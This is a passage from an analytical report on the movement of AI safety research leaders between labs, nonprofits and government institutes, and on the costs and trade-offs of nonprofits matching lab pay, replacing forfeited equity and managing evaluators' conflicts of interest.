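| Lab to another lab | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Lab to new AI company | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Lab to nonprofit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Lab to government | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lab to unknown employer or out of research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
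| Nonprofit to lab | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nonprofit to government | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nonprofit to nonprofit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government to nonprofit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **7** | **3** | **9** | **21** |

Twelve of these moves took someone out of the established labs and only two brought someone in from outside, so at face value the labs lost six leaders for every one they recruited.

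### Why the count cannot give rates

That ratio is almost certainly wrong. Beth Barnes named nine experienced people at Anthropic alone, not including Carlsmith, who had come from universities or nonprofits. Some of the nine may have joined before 2023 and not all of them lead research, but a table with only two such moves across all the labs in nearly four years clearly omits many hires.

Unequal publicity could explain the whole gap between departures and arrivals. Suppose that 20 leaders left the labs and 20 joined them from outside. If 60% of the departures became public and only 10% of the arrivals did, the table would show 12 departures and two arrivals, as it does now. These percentages are invented but plausible. Someone who resigns over safety often wants people to know, and reporters want to write about it. When a nonprofit researcher joins a lab, usually the only public trace is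 a changed profile page. Carlsmith's move is well documented because he published a long essay about it.

Press lists of resignations can also omit where people went. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) includes Leike among researchers who have left leading AI companies after raising concerns, but doesn't mention that he then joined Anthropic. A reader counting from that list would record his move between labs as a loss to the labs overall.

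The inclusion rule adds another bias. It counts Kokotajlo and Jain, who became leaders immediately by founding organisations, but excludes Hubinger, who became a leader only after joining Anthropic. Classifying people by their roles a few years after moving would add Hubinger to the arrivals, and probably some of Barnes's other names. Classifying them only by their old jobs would drop Kokotajlo and Jain, leaving Brundage as the only leader who went from a lab to a nonprofit.

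The four people who left research or whose new employer is unknown could also change these counts. If all four eventually joined nonprofits, moves from labs to nonprofits would rise from three to seven. If they all joined other labs, moves between labs would rise from four to eight.

Eleven of the 16 moves out of a lab job began at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. OpenAI has had more public upheaval than the others, and journalists follow it closely, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real. DeepMind's safety leaders may change jobs just as often but get less coverage.

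Even a complete list of moves would not show what share of leaders moved, because nobody has published how many work at labs or at nonprofits. For example, if labs had 100 leaders and nonprofits had 25, five moves in each direction would mean that labs lost 5% of their leaders and nonprofits lost 20%.

The closest available figure to a departure rate is for OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that August that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen by nearly half, from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it covers researchers of every level at a company in an unusual crisis, so it is weak evidence of how often safety leaders leave labs in an ordinary year.

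### Whether 2026 looks different

The table lists nine moves in 2026, more than in any other year, but 2024 has seven. If each of these 16 moves were equally likely to fall in either year, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 80% of the time. The moves are also not independent, since three of the nine people left OpenAI in a single month. All four unknown or non-research destinations are from 2026, partly because people who left in 2024 have had two more years to start something, as Brundage did.

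Some of the people in the apparent wave of resignations in September 2026 had already left their labs. Coxon's post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Mills. Benton published his essay two days after that interview, and Engels explained his move the next day. Both had left in August, before Coxon resigned, and Benton writes that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more about a decision he had already made. Two days after Engels' post, another DeepMind researcher announced that he had quit over safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'*. The publicity made earlier departures easier to see and may have persuaded others to leave. Similar moves in 2025 could have passed without notice.

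The better evidence of a change comes from METR and the new nonprofits. Barnes had thought only two or three of METR's staff had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. If Engels, Benton and Greenblatt all arrived after she made that estimate, they have at least doubled the number within a few months. Engels also chose METR over two labs that were trying to hire him. Sampura and Resolution have given experienced researchers two more places to lead work outside the labs, although Resolution took its best-known leader from a government institute.

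## How nonprofits and institutes compete for leaders

METR recruited two safety researchers from AI labs in August 2026, but few nonprofits have its money or reputation. To attract such people, a nonprofit can pay higher salaries, compensate them for the shares they would forfeit by leaving, or become a company with its own shares. Borrowing leaders part-time, recruiting managers from other fields and training new leaders cost much less, but produce few research leads.

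### Higher cash pay

An advertised maximum salary can be far above what anyone receives. METR advertised salaries of up to $555,000 in 2024, but the best-paid person in its tax filing for that year, Tao Lin, a member of technical staff, received $268,462, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. That includes $84,127 from a related organisation, probably the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Such filings list the best-paid staff, so probably no one else at METR earned more. METR has since raised its salaries, and some of the people listed may have worked for only part of the year.

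Beth Barnes, whom the filing lists as chief technology officer and chief executive, received $248,374, less than Lin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar pattern across the field, where founding or running a safety organisation often brings no more pay or status than technical research but much more risk and responsibility.

Paying leaders extra to run a team would be a cheap correction. An extra $75,000 a year for each of five leaders would have cost METR $375,000, less than 5% of the $8.2 million it spent in 2024. That might persuade a good researcher already on the staff to take on a team, but it would do little to attract a lab lead who would give up $1.5 million a year in shares.

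### Paying for forfeited equity

Suppose a US nonprofit hires five research leads from labs at $500,000 each, and payroll taxes and benefits add 15%. Each lead forfeits $1.5 million a year of unvested equity, as in the earlier example of a $2 million award that tripled in value. The nonprofit could replace all of that equity, or pay two-thirds of its value to allow for the risks of holding unvested shares.

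| Yearly cost of five leads (US$ million) | Matching salary only | Replacing two-thirds of lost equity | Replacing all lost equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Equity replacement | 0 | 5.00 | 7.50 |
| Excise tax on high pay | 0 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| **Total** | **2.9** | **8.5** | **11.5** |
| **Share of METR's 2024 spending** | **35%** | **103%** | **140%** |

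A US charity that pays an employee more than $1 million in a year owes a 21% excise tax on the excess, so replacing all of a lead's equity costs an extra $210,000.

METR could afford more now than in 2024 because it has secured commitments of about $71 million. If five leads each had two and a half years left to vest, fully replacing their compensation over that period would cost about $29 million, or 41% of the new money. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) suggested that each of its three main research programmes could use about $5 million in 2026, so five fully compensated leads would cost more per year than two of those programmes.

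A nonprofit could replace a research lead's unvested Anthropic shares with quarterly payments that also stop if the lead leaves. The payments should be fixed in dollars. Tying them to Anthropic's share price would match the value of the lost shares more closely, but it would give a lead who may have to assess Anthropic a reason to want the price to rise.

METR's listed benefits include a budget for management coaching but no payment for shares that a hire gives up by leaving a lab. It is willing to exceed its salary range for exceptional people, so it could still agree privately to make up for the loss.

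When OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, it came close to fully replacing the industry pay of two researchers it recruited from Google. In 2016 it paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million, about a sixth of its spending that year, and Ian Goodfellow more than $800,000, according to its tax filing. Despite this pay, Goodfellow returned to Google in 2017.

### Becoming a company

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment and give its staff equity. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars, partly to attract and retain talented people. The change served as a recruitment policy, and it also gave staff a financial interest in OpenAI's commercial success. That interest is much of what safety nonprofits now compete against.

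Smaller organisations have taken the same route for narrower reasons. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could support careful reasoning, spun off its research assistant, Elicit, in 2023 so that the product could grow as a business. Elicit is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Goodfire, founded in 2024 to sell interpretability tools, is also a public benefit corporation. Its co-founder Tom McGrath had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team.

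Goodfire also competes with nonprofits for junior researchers. Some former fellows of a Massachusetts training programme have joined Goodfire and others have joined Redwood, according to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*.

The for-profit route suits only work that somebody will buy. 80,000 Hours reports that plenty of funding is available for new technical safety organisations, especially for-profit ones working on interpretability and security. Public assessments of whether a lab might lose control of its models have fewer obvious customers, and the richest are the labs themselves.

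*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes how Apollo Research charges for its work and limits the resulting conflict of interest. Apollo asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. An evaluator with a handful of large customers still has a reason not to offend them. If its staff also held shares in it, they would personally lose money when a lab took its business elsewhere.

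Shares in a small company may not attract a lab lead either. Replacing $1.5 million a year for four years takes $6 million of equity, which is 12% of a company worth $50 million. Five such leads would need 60%. The company would have to offer much less and rely on the hope of growth, which is less persuasive to someone who already holds shares they can sell.

A new company can also do different work from what its founders did before. In 2025, three people from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, founded Mechanize, which builds training environments meant to help AI automate ordinary jobs. Its founding did not give safety nonprofits another research leader.

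AE Studio, a machine learning consultancy of 160 people, spends its profits on alignment research, according to its job advertisement *Alignment Research Manager*. It therefore does not need to sell the research or rely on donors to fund it. But the funding depends on the consultancy's business, and few safety nonprofits have a profitable business to draw on.

### Secondments and part-time roles

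In a secondment, an employer lends an employee to another organisation for a fixed period. If a lab lent a research lead to a nonprofit and treated the time as continued service, the lead's shares would keep vesting and the nonprofit might pay nothing. The lab would have to agree, though, and the lead would still be its employee. That could be acceptable for basic research on how models work, but it would be a serious problem for an organisation that assesses the lab.

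Government institutes have borrowed leaders from universities, where conflicts of interest are smaller. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, became a research director at the British taskforce that turned into AISI and kept his university post. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and many nonprofits for up to two years, extendable by two more. The Act does not cover ordinary companies, so an agency cannot use it to borrow a lead from OpenAI. An agency can use it to borrow a lead from a nonprofit, but the nonprofit then has to work without that person.

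METR's *Updates* reported in October 2026 that METR and Redwood had each sent an employee to spend three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and that the two found several new vulnerabilities. Placements like this give independent researchers some of the access that draws people to labs, so they may help METR keep its staff. But they don't bring in new leaders, and they give the lab three weeks to assess someone it might want to hire.

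Part-time work is easier to arrange. Hiring a lead who earns $500,000 a year for one day a week costs $100,000 a year. If each junior researcher needs two to three hours of supervision a week, that day is enough for about three of them. Some lab staff already supervise outsiders, as Neel Nanda does through MATS. But a part-time lead cannot easily take responsibility for a whole team's results, handle a crisis on a day they are away or build an organisation around a research agenda.

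### Managers from other fields

80,000 Hours thinks someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could make a large difference at a leading safety organisation, even with little direct experience of AI. It also expects demand for experienced managers to grow as AI does more of the work, because someone has to check the output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

Safety organisations struggle to find experience and commitment in the same person. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that when they look for senior operations staff, they mostly find junior candidates who care about the mission and senior candidates who do not. An experienced grantmaker told its author, Zurek, that outsiders with long careers do not always work out, and that it is usually safer to hire a committed young person and wait for them to gain experience. Zurek points out that the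 grantmaker also started young, which might incline them to this view. Neither remark is specifically about research managers, but employers looking for one face a similar choice.

Outside hiring can also occasionally supply research leads, if a method carries over from another field. METR runs trials of how much AI speeds up software developers, and in late 2025 it hired Tom Cunningham, a senior economist and former OpenAI data scientist. An economist who knows how to design such a trial can lead one without having worked on AI safety, but would need years to develop an agenda in interpretability.

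### Training research managers

Fellowships, the short programmes that introduce people to safety research, train most of their managers on the job. GovAI's *Research Management Associate/Research Manager (Fellowship)* advertised for someone to help with its seasonal programmes in London and aim to take primary responsibility for the early 2026 one. Pivotal Research recruited several managers for a two-month fellowship in early 2025, at £42,000 a year for full-time work. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative asks for at least six years of experience, while MATS asks for two to five.

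In May 2026 a researcher who had managed six groups on MARS, a mentoring programme, publicly argued for short management contracts. The contracts would go to technical researchers who have published but don't yet have a full-time job. They would spend about three months managing five research groups, each with one mentor and three or four juniors, and then return to research.

A manager in this position sees five mentors choose problems, divide work and deal with failure. The researcher argues that someone who joined five projects as a participant would need more than a year to see as much. The manager also gets to know 15 to 20 juniors and five established researchers, who may later offer a job or a reference. The drawbacks are three months without progress on one's own research and the emotional strain of managing people. Anyone who has not yet published as a first author should probably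 do so before taking the role.

The case is openly one-sided because it was meant to point out overlooked benefits. It rests on the experience of one person who was considering a permanent move into management. Nobody has followed a group of contract managers to see whether they became leaders sooner than similar researchers who kept doing research.

A three-month contract can supply managers quickly. At Pivotal's salary, each one costs £10,500 for full-time work, so METR could pay for about three dozen with one top salary. These contracts are much less likely to supply research leads, because the mentor still chooses the research questions. Watching someone make good decisions may not teach a person to make them, especially in three months, when few projects run long enough to show whether the original idea was good.

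The scheme could still help a researcher who has good ideas but has never run a team, and who may lack skills in planning, staffing and maintaining morale. To get leads from it, a nonprofit would have to add a second stage, in which the returning researcher chooses a small project, supervises two or three people and is responsible for the result. That takes a year or two and some of an existing lead's time, which nonprofits are short of.

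### Objections to high pay

Some donors dislike high charity salaries because they fear that well-paid staff will exaggerate a charity's value to protect their jobs. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, paid much less than the private sector for essentially this reason, according to someone who worked there. But a research lead who could earn more at a lab has little reason to exaggerate to keep a charity job. One donor who shares the worry accepts this argument, and gives competitive pay only about 2% of the weight in deciding whether to donate.

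Resentment among colleagues is a more serious concern. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (2012) told some University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's salary. Those who earned less than the typical colleague in similar work became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. A nonprofit's tax filing makes its highest salaries public.

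Avoiding resentment among existing staff can cost as much as the new hire. Suppose a nonprofit pays ten researchers $300,000 each and hires a lead at $500,000. If it then gives the ten researchers raises of $50,000 each, hiring the lead costs $1 million a year in total. An employer can limit this cost by tying the higher salary to the job of leading a team, so that existing staff can earn it too. Compensating a new hire for lost lab shares is harder to defend, since a colleague who turned down a lab in 2023 to join the nonprofit gets nothing for making a similar sacrifice.

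High pay might also attract people who care less about the mission. The evidence from field experiments is mixed. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that offered a higher salary for the same public job in randomly chosen areas. The higher salary attracted abler applicants, with no sign that they were less motivated by public service. But *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that when advertisements for health workers in Uganda suggested higher earnings, fewer people with a strong wish to help others applied. People seem to have taken the higher pay as a sign that the job did less for the community.

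Neither job is much like running an AI safety team, but the amounts in the AI case suggest that replacing equity is riskier than matching salaries. A lab lead who moves to METR for an equal salary still gives up equity, so the move selects for people who value the work. If METR replaced all the equity, the lead would give up nothing, and METR would have to judge commitment another way. Its two-day work trials can test skill much better than they test motives.

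The remaining objection is that bidding moves leaders between organizations without creating new ones. If METR and Redwood compete for the same person, one of them just pays more for that person. A lab such as Anthropic can also respond to a nonprofit's offer by granting the employee more shares. The employee is then paid more to stay at the lab, and donors have spent months on a failed negotiation.

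This is largely right in the short run, when the number of research leads is fixed. It is less true if the lead would do more useful work in the new job. People who think independent checks on labs are scarce will count a move from a lab to METR as a gain, even though the field has not grown. Higher pay can also add a leader by attracting a senior scientist from another field or keeping someone who was about to leave safety work. Over several years, higher pay may also give junior researchers a better reason to learn to supervise. Nonprofits would do the least good by bidding for each other's leads. Their money would probably go further on candidates from outside safety research.

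### When an evaluator's staff own lab shares

Hiring from labs creates a conflict of interest if recruits still hold vested shares in a company they assess. Suppose a METR employee holds 100,000 Anthropic shares worth $83 each. If the employee writes a critical report that lowers the price by 5%, they lose $415,000, most of a year's pay at the top of METR's range. The employee might still be fair, or might even be too harsh to prove it, but readers of the report can't tell.

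Apollo recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. The rule is clear, but it can exclude the people who know most about the lab being evaluated. At METR, the same rule would keep anyone with a financial interest in Anthropic out of a large part of the work, because METR announced at least six reviews, tests or evaluations of Anthropic's models and systems in 2026.

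METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. An employee who holds lab shares would therefore sell them or step aside if possible, and METR would otherwise disclose the holding. Readers could then discount the findings, but they would have to guess by how much.

METR also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Since the listing, Anthropic's staff have become an obvious source of money for safety nonprofits that want to raise pay. METR turns down this money to stay independent, so it has a harder time matching lab pay.

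Barnes faced the problem herself after leaving OpenAI. She sold all her shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, but she had to wait. OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell, Barnes writes, and did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021, before she could sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of them. The pledge removed most of her personal gain, but if the shares had been worth $2 million, she would still have had $400,000 at stake, plus an interest in what her chosen charities would receive.

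Anthropic's limits on sales mean that a lead who moved to METR in December 2026 could probably not sell all their shares until spring 2027. An evaluator who has read a lab's confidential risk assessments may also know something that would move its share price, and insider-trading law would bar them from trading until that information became public. The safest course is to sell, or set up a 10b5-1 plan, before starting work on the lab.

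Selling shares can also bring a large tax bill, which the US government can postpone for its recruits but nonprofits such as METR cannot. A federal official who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax if the money goes into government bonds or diversified funds. For an early Anthropic employee whose shares have risen from cents to tens of dollars, postponing the tax could be worth more than several years' difference in salary between a government job and one at METR.
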